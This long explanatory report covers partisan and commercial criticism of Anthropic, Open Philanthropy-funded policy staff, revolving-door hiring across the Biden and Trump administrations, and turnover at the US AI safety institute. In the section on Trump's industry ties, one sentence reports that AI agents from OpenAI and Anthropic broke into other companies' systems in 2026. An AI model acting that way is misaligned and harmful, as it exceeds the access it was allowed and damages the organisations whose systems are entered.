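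Dario Amodei answered the charge of partisanship on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic, like other large AI companies, had hired both Republicans and Democrats, and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first administration. He listed the company's work with the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department that July. He also pointed to the main policy on which the company had fought the White House, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove. The margin overstates the agreement, since Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to drop it after a compromise failed. Still, the vote shows that opposition to the ban was not limited to Democrats.

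Amodei answered the commercial charge by citing SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. It exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and he said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The law therefore covered Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, but almost no startups. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted the law to crush small rivals. It doesn't show what the company wanted from federal rules, and a requirement to publish procedures that Anthropic was already writing would have added little burden.

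### Did hiring former Biden officials hurt Anthropic?

Anthropic's hiring seems to have caused resentment before Sacks made his charge. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information, a technology news site, that the company had "aggravated" people working on AI in the Trump administration by hiring several former Biden staffers in early 2025. In June Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but it then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

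No public evidence shows that this annoyance changed a policy. The Defense Department agreed to its $200 million deal with Anthropic after Kelly had joined the company. The relationship broke down in February 2026 because Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Digital Journal's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026)). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

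On 1 March, two days after that order, Sacks shared a clip of Andreessen's interview with Weiss and made his claim about Biden's AI staffers joining Anthropic. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America. The group went further than Sacks, writing that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the "aggressive agenda" Andreessen described. Andreessen had not named the people he met, so nobody outside the meetings could know whether they were the same people.

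The courts have treated the dispute as one about speech and security. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's action was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). Anthropic had also sued in Washington, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026). The administration was divided too. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior defence official had contradicted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had suggested that relations with the company were mended. The hires may have made some officials more hostile, but the public record gives other reasons for each decision.

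### The September 2026 attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration widened its criticism from one company to a movement. Several AI leaders had called for slower development, and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had drawn a great deal of attention with a warning about AI. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated".

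That week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks called groups linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules likely to handicap the United States. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collected these remarks, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Hegseth had already attacked Anthropic's "defective altruism" in February.

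The most detailed version was a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump, which circulated in the White House the following week. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people at the centre of its network. A section on "the Anthropic knot" covered their ties to the movement, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. The article also reported a view among Trump's staff and allies that Anthropic employed too many "Biden-era liberals".

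Those named have denied belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early on, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has also said he is not a member. These denials don't address the relationships. The marriage is real, and TIME found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But the parts of the memo that Curi and Caputo published concern beliefs and friendships, and do not identify any Biden-era rule that effective altruists wrote to help Anthropic.

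In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) saw the campaign as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. A Politico poll cited in the article found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, far more people than belong to the small effective altruism movement or to any one party.

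### Did the ties serve the Democratic Party?

The donors' politics are the best evidence for the charge of partisanship. Moskovitz gave $38 million to a group supporting Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, according to Fox News. Amodei reportedly endorsed Harris and has given extensively to Democrats. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. Respondents were about 32 on average and most were highly educated, so the lean may partly reflect the kind of people who join. Still, a Republican could reasonably doubt that a network with these politics would be neutral.

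Funding for technology fellows did not reflect those politics, at least in Congress, where Horizon and TechCongress have both divided their fellows fairly evenly between the parties. A party operation would be unlikely to give its opponents free expert staff. Critics could reply, correctly, that a donor who wants a particular AI policy needs allies in both parties, but that would make the fellowships a campaign for that policy rather than for the Democratic Party.

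Former officials also went to many companies, and more joined OpenAI than Anthropic. Anthropic attracted several of the most senior officials working on AI, but any company that wanted recent government AI expertise in early 2025 had to recruit mostly from the Biden administration.

Anthropic's policy staff is politically mixed. In March 2026 Fox News named four people there who had worked for Democratic politicians and three who had worked for Republicans. It also named Chris Liddell, a former Trump official on the company's board, and two Republicans on its national security council. One of the two council members, Josh Hodges, defended the company he advises, telling Fox News that it was "putting America first". Fox News chose the names to illustrate the dispute, so they do not show the balance across the whole staff.

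The policies themselves have had support from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican, co-wrote the 2023 licensing framework. Amodei named Hawley and fellow Republican Tom Cotton as senators who share his view that selling advanced chips to China would help its Communist Party win the AI race. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, testified about China to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Pete Ricketts (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Each party is also divided over AI risk. Elon Musk, who backed Trump's 2024 campaign, joined the September 2026 calls for slower AI development, and a Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' views on AI safety were "bullshit".

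Cruz attacked the work against algorithmic discrimination in his letters. That work did matter more to Democrats, but it came largely from officials outside Open Philanthropy's network.

### Which companies would the rules have helped?

The commercial charge depends on which rule is in question, because reporting, licensing and export controls would have affected different companies.

| Policy | Who would bear the cost | Who could gain | Company positions |
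|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of very large training runs (2023 order) | The richest labs, plus some small developers of biological models | General-purpose developers below the threshold | Anthropic backs transparency rules; Altman wanted rules only for frontier systems |
| Licensing of advanced models (proposed in 2023) | All developers covered, smaller ones most in proportion to their size | Labs with large legal and safety teams | OpenAI for, Anthropic's Jack Clark against |
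| Limits on chip exports to China | Nvidia, other chip suppliers and Chinese developers | American labs generally | Anthropic for; Nvidia has lobbied against tighter limits |

The reporting rule is poor evidence for the charge. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, with chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, a training run at the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. A company with that much to spend could also afford the paperwork, and a typical startup would never have come near the threshold. The fixed threshold would have covered more companies as chips got cheaper, though the Commerce Department had the power to change it.

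Models trained mainly on biological data were an exception. Their threshold was a thousand times lower, so by the same arithmetic a training run costing about $140,000 would have triggered the rule. That could have burdened small biotechnology companies and university groups. But these groups were not competing with Anthropic or OpenAI to build chatbots, so it is hard to see how the two labs would have profited.

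Cruz wrote that numerous groups had warned that the order would stifle new competitors, and he quoted NetChoice, a trade group that represents large technology platforms. He also cited an article about Altman's reaction to the order, in which Altman warned against slowing down smaller companies. NetChoice and Altman could both have cited concern for startups to protect their own interests, but established companies do not usually complain about rules designed to protect them.

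Export controls match Anthropic's interests much better. They hold back Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic has repeatedly called for strict controls, including in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the Trump administration's AI strategy. But Google, Meta and OpenAI would also gain from weaker Chinese competition, so the controls gave Anthropic no particular advantage over its American rivals. Anthropic has also chosen to give up revenue by refusing to sell its services to firms under Chinese control, which suggests that its concern about China is not purely commercial.

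Of the three policies, licensing would have protected established labs the most, because a small company has much less revenue to cover the cost of an application. But Moskovitz held shares in Anthropic, whose co-founder opposed licensing, and the policy never became law.

Some large companies have nevertheless taken the commercial charge seriously. In 2026, while the Trump administration was preparing a voluntary review of new models, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade it to adopt tighter restrictions. According to a news report quoted by Techdirt, they feared that this could lock in the two labs' lead and harm businesses that rely on open models. The executives had their own products to protect, and they were worried about Trump's rules, not Biden's. But their fears support the general point that safety rules can favour the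 leading developers, regardless of which party is in power or where its officials used to work.

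## Why do progressive critics object to the same ties?

Progressive critics make two largely unrelated complaints, and either could be right without the other. Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as bias and surveillance, say that Open Philanthropy's network drew Washington's attention towards a speculative catastrophe. Watchdog groups say that AI companies of every kind hire former Democratic officials to weaken regulation and win government contracts.

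### How could fear of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attended the Senate's first AI forum in September 2023. She told Politico's Brendan Bordelon that the network's fixation on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared it would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

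Suresh Venkatasubramanian spent 15 months at OSTP, working largely on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He told Bordelon that Congress has so little patience for technology that people feel "we get one shot". If lawmakers use that chance on catastrophic risks, a bill on bias or privacy may wait years for another. He also worried that lawmakers might adopt the network's priorities without knowing who had paid for the advice.

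This argument holds only if Congress's attention is limited, the network redirected it, and Congress would otherwise have focused on present harms. The last condition is the hardest to show. The argument also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Venkatasubramanian called the idea science fiction, so for him any time Congress gave it was wasted. Someone who thought AI might kill millions of people would want Congress to use its one chance on that risk.

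Raji also thought her side had less money and was less organised. Civil rights and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, had just held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, but she said the effective altruists were "much more coordinated". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that AI ethics researchers make the same complaint, and that some people in AI safety deny there is an imbalance. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. That is about twice what Open Philanthropy had given CSET, though CSET was only one of its grantees.

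### What did RAND and Open Philanthropy reply?

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Bordelon that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as other effects of AI. This is true of analysts, but it does not quite answer Venkatasubramanian, because a Senate committee can't add weeks to its calendar the way a think tank can hire another researcher.

Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine replied that it funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. He did not say how much of the money they received. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quotes an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which suggests that the funder cared about its fellows' outlook but did not insist on it. The fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks",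 but it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later page about the fellowship left this language out.

### Did the AI executive order neglect present harms?

Biden signed the AI executive order about two weeks after Politico published these warnings, and its breadth suggests that the people who wrote it cared about more than catastrophe. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, found that it assigned work to more than 50 federal bodies across eight policy areas, one of which was safety and security.

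The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing discrimination law in cases involving AI. It also required the Labor Department to publish principles that employers could use to protect workers from harm, including harm from the data employers collect about them. CITRIS Policy Lab's *White House Executive Order on AI* (2023) lists deadlines of 90 days for the heads of federal civil rights offices to meet and 240 days for work on privacy-protecting technology in federal agencies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) compared government rules with AI companies' own policies and found that the order covered worker displacement but none of the company policies did.

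People who shared the critics' priorities mostly welcomed the order. Data & Society, a research institute with Venkatasubramanian on its board, was "heartened" by the order's attention to real-world harms and thought it drew heavily on the Blueprint. Jayapal and Markey (2023), two progressive Democrats in Congress, applauded Biden for including the Blueprint's principles. The digital rights group Fight for the Future (2023) doubted that the order would make anyone safer, particularly from police use of AI, but accepted that Biden had told agencies to address existing harms.

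The critics have a better case about the order's legal force. It required developers of the largest models to file reports but gave employers only nonbinding principles, though federal agencies did face binding rules on their own use of AI. The difference between developers and employers may be due more to existing law than to the personnel network, because Biden had no equivalent of the Defense Production Act to make companies report on bias. Trump revoked the order and then told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025).

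### Did Congress spend its attention on catastrophe?

The order is evidence about the White House, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress. The warnings of catastrophe do not seem to have achieved much there. Even the one Senate AI forum on "doomsday scenarios" included Janet Haven, the director of Data & Society, who described her institute in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) as one that studies the social implications of AI.

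The senators' roadmap of May 2024 still disappointed groups on the left. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, complained that it "de-emphasizes or is silent on key public interest values". Raji had feared this result, but the roadmap's most prominent request was for more spending on AI, which suggests that the neglect came more from enthusiasm for AI than from fear of it.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, offers a similar explanation. She studied six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and participants described some kinds of regulation as unworkable or even anti-American. Two of the hearings dealt with present concerns, namely journalism and election deepfakes. The industry and the safety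 network overlap somewhat, however. For example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified at one hearing and warned about AI and biological weapons.

Congress passed little of what either side wanted. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI measures enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from annual defence bills, and the typical measure ordered a study or supported research. The observatory is part of CSET, so it has a tie to Open Philanthropy, but anyone can check its list. In those five years Congress passed neither a licensing scheme for AI nor a general privacy law. Venkatasubramanian was probably right that Congress had little attention to spare, but the network did not get the legislation it wanted either.

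Few members of Congress seem to have adopted the network's outlook. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to research every member's public statements and another to score them. By these rough scores, only about 20 of the 535 members appeared to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and several of those worried mainly about losing a race to China. Two of the 20, Richard Blumenthal and Mike Rounds, had hosted Horizon fellows in 2023, though both were already leading work on AI legislation.

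### What have researchers measured?

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count, based on 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows how many documents mentioned each risk and how many described specific measures against it in detail.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures |
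|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Federal documents mentioned dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination, but almost as many had detailed measures against discrimination as against dangerous capabilities. Privacy was ahead of both. The critics' complaint looks strongest on labour, which the documents rarely discussed. But they discussed AI turning against people, which Venkatasubramanian mocked as "Terminator", about as rarely.

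These numbers are a limited test of crowding out. Hung and colleagues counted a minor proposal and a major executive order equally, and they relied on an AI model to classify the documents. They also did not report how the numbers changed over time. If mentions of discrimination had fallen after 2022 while mentions of dangerous capabilities rose, that would support the critics. The documents are dated, so the comparison is possible.

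The network concentrated on Washington, so state governments offer a rough contrast. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that state AI committees wrote a good deal about bias and misinformation but gave no attention in their reports to AI pursuing its own goals. The network may be one reason federal officials consider that idea, though the federal government's responsibility for national security would make it more interested in extreme risks anyway.

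The best experimental evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

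The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people can hold only one worry at a time, but much weaker evidence about how a committee chair with room for one bill would act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined the distraction argument premise by premise and found little evidence for its causal claims, though it accepted that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

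On this evidence, the network probably added catastrophic risks to Washington's agenda without displacing present harms. A smaller effect, such as one senator choosing a biosecurity bill over a privacy bill, would not show up in any of these studies.

### Why does the Revolving Door Project want former officials kept out?

The Revolving Door Project focuses more on who pays former Biden officials now than on what they believed. It argues that AI companies hire them to get "lax regulations" and "lucrative contracts", and to prepare for the next Democratic president. It therefore wants that president to keep senior recruits from the AI industry out of high-level jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement.

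The Revolving Door Project's main example is OpenAI. The company has said it cares about child safety, but two industry groups it works with lobbied against a California bill to limit children's access to chatbots. OpenAI has also pressed Congress to override state AI laws, and its executives helped set up a political fund for AI-friendly candidates in both parties. The Revolving Door Project is just as critical of Anthropic, which presents itself as the ethical alternative and which the group calls "anything but". It points out that both companies wanted faster federal permits for data centres.

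The group also sees a political downside for Democrats. In a 2025 column for The American Prospect, it wrote that Democrats had won elections that November by promising to tackle energy costs, which data centres were pushing up. It complained that some in the party did not welcome the public's revolt. In January 2026 it was one of 11 groups that wrote to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, about what they called deep ties between Big Tech and the leaders of his new AI commission, according to Axios. One of those leaders, Ted Lieu, is among the members of Congress most worried about AI catastrophe.

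The group's case is weakest where it infers influence from hiring. Its newsletter documents jobs, lobbying and donations, but does not identify a rule that a former official weakened or a contract that one secured. The motive it attributes to the companies is plausible, since they want weaker rules and government contracts, and former officials know how the government works.

Former officials also had ordinary reasons to take the jobs. Political appointees lose their posts when the presidency changes hands, and AI companies pay well and want people who know the subject. Some officials may also have thought they could make the technology safer from inside. The Revolving Door Project answers that people with such good credentials, including career staff whom the Trump administration pushed out, could have found work outside AI and government relations. It calls their choice to help AI companies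 build political power "revealing". This criticism seems fair for a former diplomat who now lobbies for a chatbot company, but it is harsher on an AI specialist, for whom the AI industry is the obvious private employer.

A ban would also deprive the next administration of some of the few people who have worked on AI both in government and at a frontier lab. Biden's ethics pledge was milder. It barred new appointees for two years from matters specifically involving a former employer, but it did not cover rules for the whole industry, which the Revolving Door Project cares about most. A president could extend the pledge to those rules, though an AI adviser subject to it would then have to stay out of most of the job.

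### Where do the progressive and Republican critics agree?

| Question | Researchers on present harms | Revolving Door Project | Republican critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money worries them most? | Open Philanthropy's | AI companies' | Open Philanthropy's and Anthropic's |
| What is the danger for policy? | Too little protection from present harms | Weak rules and easy contracts | Too much regulation |
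| Is Anthropic different from its rivals? | No, licensing would help it too | No | Yes, and worse |
| What should change? | Rules for AI systems already in use | Keep industry recruits out of senior AI posts | Investigate borrowed staff and cut regulation |

Both sides dislike private money that reaches government through intermediaries. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a separate foundation. Senator Cruz sought similar information when he asked agencies for the names and agreements of their borrowed staff. The Revolving Door Project hopes to expand its list with freedom of information requests, which the Washington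 Examiner used to get the Buchanan records. A public register of who pays fellows and borrowed staff would meet a demand from both sides.

Progressive and conservative critics disagree about how donor-funded staff influenced the agenda. Venkatasubramanian feared that such staff would push discrimination off the agenda, whereas Cruz accused them of adding it. They were partly talking about different donors, since Cruz meant Eric Schmidt. But they also disagreed about the work itself, as Venkatasubramanian had helped write the founding document of the work Cruz attacked.

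Critics also disagree about the officials who joined companies. In the interview that MRC Free Speech America publicised, Marc Andreessen called the Biden team's supposed push to centralise AI "absolutely horrifying". The Revolving Door Project expects such officials to be lenient with the industry. Both could be right only if the officials favoured rules that were strict for small companies and comfortable for large ones. Raji objected to licensing on those grounds, which puts her close to Andreessen on this point.

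The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic differs from other AI companies. It "has broken with the rest of the industry" by calling for tougher standards, including in the states, according to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*. Two political funds linked to the company have supported Alex Bores, a Democrat who put AI at the centre of his campaign. But Anthropic has wanted much the same things as OpenAI on data centres and government contracts.

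The Revolving Door Project also criticises Anthropic for giving $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May 2026 and for hiring Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with links to Trump. These facts support the group's view that Anthropic behaves like any other large company, and make it harder for Republicans to argue that Anthropic is an arm of the Democratic Party.

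## Do Republican administrations have similar ties?

The second Trump administration also has close ties to the AI industry, mainly through investors and companies, whereas the best-known ties under Biden were through think tanks with a philanthropic funder. Several of President Trump's AI officials came from firms that invest in AI companies. Some of his former officials have joined OpenAI or Anthropic, as have some of Biden's.

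### Which officials came from technology investors and companies?

The Revolving Door Project, the watchdog group that counted former Biden officials in the industry, started a similar project on the Trump administration in July 2026. The title of the newsletter announcing it, *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), makes the group's opinion clear. Of the seven people profiled, only three had run anything in government. Two others sat on an advisory council, and Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, held no government post. The newsletter also gives the wrong year for the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, so its entries need checking.

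| Official | Earlier work | Post under Trump | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures | White House adviser on AI and crypto | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House adviser on AI | January 2025 to about June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm, later an executive at Scale AI | Director of OSTP | From March 2025 |
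| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Director of OPM | From July 2025 |
| Peter Bowman-Davis | Engineering fellow at Andreessen Horowitz | Acting chief AI officer at the health department | By July 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | Leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) | January to May 2025 |

Other sources support the tracker's main entries. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* independently reported that Sacks had stepped back and that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. Kupor and Kratsios needed Senate confirmation, so their posts are on the public record. The entry for Bowman-Davis is less certain. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, repeats it but takes it from the tracker.

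Kratsios left Thiel's firm for Trump's first White House, then joined Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before returning to government. The newsletter leaves out Scale AI, although that job ties him to the industry more closely than his work for Thiel does. Kupor, a former technology investor, now runs OPM, which issues guidance to other agencies on borrowing outside staff through IPA assignments.

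### How did Sacks keep his investments?

Sacks was a special government employee, a category meant for people who work no more than 130 days in any 365. They are exempt from the federal ban on outside pay for government work. Senator Cruz had asked the Federal Trade Commission about such employees in 2024, when he was looking for industry influence on Biden.

The Revolving Door Project objects that Sacks stayed on for well over 130 days after his appointment. But the limit counts days worked, so someone working about two and a half days a week could stay for years. The elapsed time does not by itself show that he broke the limit, but it is a reason to ask for his work records.

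The conflict-of-interest statute still applied to him, but in 2025 the White House gave him two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI, that let him lawfully make policy while keeping some technology investments. Because he kept those financial interests, his conflict is more direct than any found among Biden's AI staff.

After leaving the job in March 2026, he became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. By the group's count, 12 of its 13 members were executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, including Marc Andreessen and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison. The council only gives advice, though in November 2026 the White House said Trump had commissioned a report from it on AI's risks.

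### How much influence did Andreessen Horowitz have?

Marc Andreessen, who accused Biden's officials of planning to protect two or three large AI companies, helped choose their replacements. In December 2024 he said he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping pick staff for technology, business and other areas. Krishnan and Kupor came from his firm, which has stakes in more than 100 AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI.

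This resembles Jason Matheny's recruitment of Buchanan from CSET, because in both cases people hired former colleagues whose views they knew. But Matheny was a government official at the time, while Andreessen was a private investor whose firm stood to gain from the policies his candidates would make. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's AI executive order and would have looked for people with Andreessen's views anyway, so Andreessen's help does not prove that he changed the administration's direction.

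Reports about particular decisions are better evidence. The Revolving Door Project cites a Bloomberg report that Andreessen Horowitz influenced the contents of a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. It also says that Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly persuaded Trump in May 2026 to stop an order regulating frontier models, and that Trump later issued a softer version. One former White House official claimed that Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist could veto any AI proposal.

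That last claim comes from a single unnamed person and seems exaggerated. The other two reports link companies or investors with a stake in the outcome to the contents of particular orders. The only comparable evidence for the Biden administration concerns RAND's work on the 2023 order, and RAND did not own AI companies.

### Did the administration always favour the industry?

Trump administration officials at first strongly opposed AI regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a Platformer column, reported that officials were reconsidering about a year later because of a new frontier model. Its author disclosed an engagement to an Anthropic employee, but other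 reports also describe a change.

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other labs. Nothing in Biden's order came as close to licensing. The Republican administration behind the controls had recently employed two prominent technology investors to run AI policy, so their presence did not guarantee lenient treatment for every company. But Anthropic had already quarrelled with the White House, and a rule aimed at one lab may help its competitors.

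By then the people with the most influence had changed. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both from Wall Street, had taken leading roles. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing Sacks and Krishnan's work inside the White House, including their campaign to override state AI laws. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily run that office in addition to his intelligence and AI duties. Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, did not come from an AI company either.

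Some Trump supporters share the progressive complaint about industry ties. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in 2026, Democrats and conservatives both blamed the president's links to the technology industry for his limited response, according to The Jerusalem Post. One of the conservatives, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, called the White House's regulation of AI inadequate.

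### Who has run the AI Safety Institute under Trump?

The institute survived the change of president with much the same job. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that it narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, and that an early draft of the 2025 renaming announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. The department chose a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

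Its leadership changed much more. Of the seven leaders the Commerce Department announced in 2024, Elizabeth Kelly and Elham Tabassi left in early 2025. Paul Christiano stayed, and the OpenAI Foundation described his government experience as spanning two administrations. It is unclear how long the other four remained.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns as director. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had researched how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A Trump agency had thus chosen someone with a background similar to that of Christiano, whom Biden's commerce secretary had hired.

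Burns lasted only days, and accounts of his removal differ. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he was still completing the hiring process when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

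The Post's explanation is plausible, because Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products less than two months earlier. But the administration did not treat every tie to the company as disqualifying. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, continued to advise the institute, perhaps because his job was less prominent than the director's.

The department's second choice, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that, like RAND, runs federally funded research centres. He had also directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, three months after he took over (Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026)). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. Raman was previously dean of engineering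 at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026).

The institute still had no permanent leader on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress the institute's findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research.

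### Which Republicans has Anthropic recruited?

Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell to its board on 13 February 2026. He had been deputy chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term, and before that a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). The appointment did not quickly repair the company's relations with Trump, who issued an order against its products two weeks later.

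Anthropic's national security advisory council already included several people with Republican credentials. Roy Blunt, a former senator from Missouri, had chaired the Senate Republican Policy Committee, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. ExecutiveBiz also lists Patrick Shanahan, who was acting defence secretary in Trump's first administration, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who headed its nuclear weapons agency. The members help Anthropic find uses for AI in government and deepen its government partnerships, so they could be valuable commercially as well as politically.

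The company has also hired from Trump's second administration. In September 2026 Sihao Huang became its head of frontier compute strategy, after leading OSTP's AI team, where his work included national security and semiconductors. Like Tarun Chhabra, who came from Biden's NSC, he brought experience of chip policy to a company that depends on chips.

### Who has gone to OpenAI?

*美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), an October report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, mentioned Huang's move. It counted at least two former Trump officials Anthropic had appointed that year, including Liddell, and at least three at OpenAI. One of OpenAI's recruits, Thomas Lind, had handled AI policy at the White House cyber office and now works on cybersecurity and strategic risk for the company.

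Another was Dean Ball, a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired him to lead a new policy team. Ball had come to OSTP from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank that the industrialist Charles Koch has long supported. Critics object to Biden staff moving from a donor-funded think tank to the White House and then to a frontier lab. Ball took the same path, but from a think tank whose donor was on the other side of politics.

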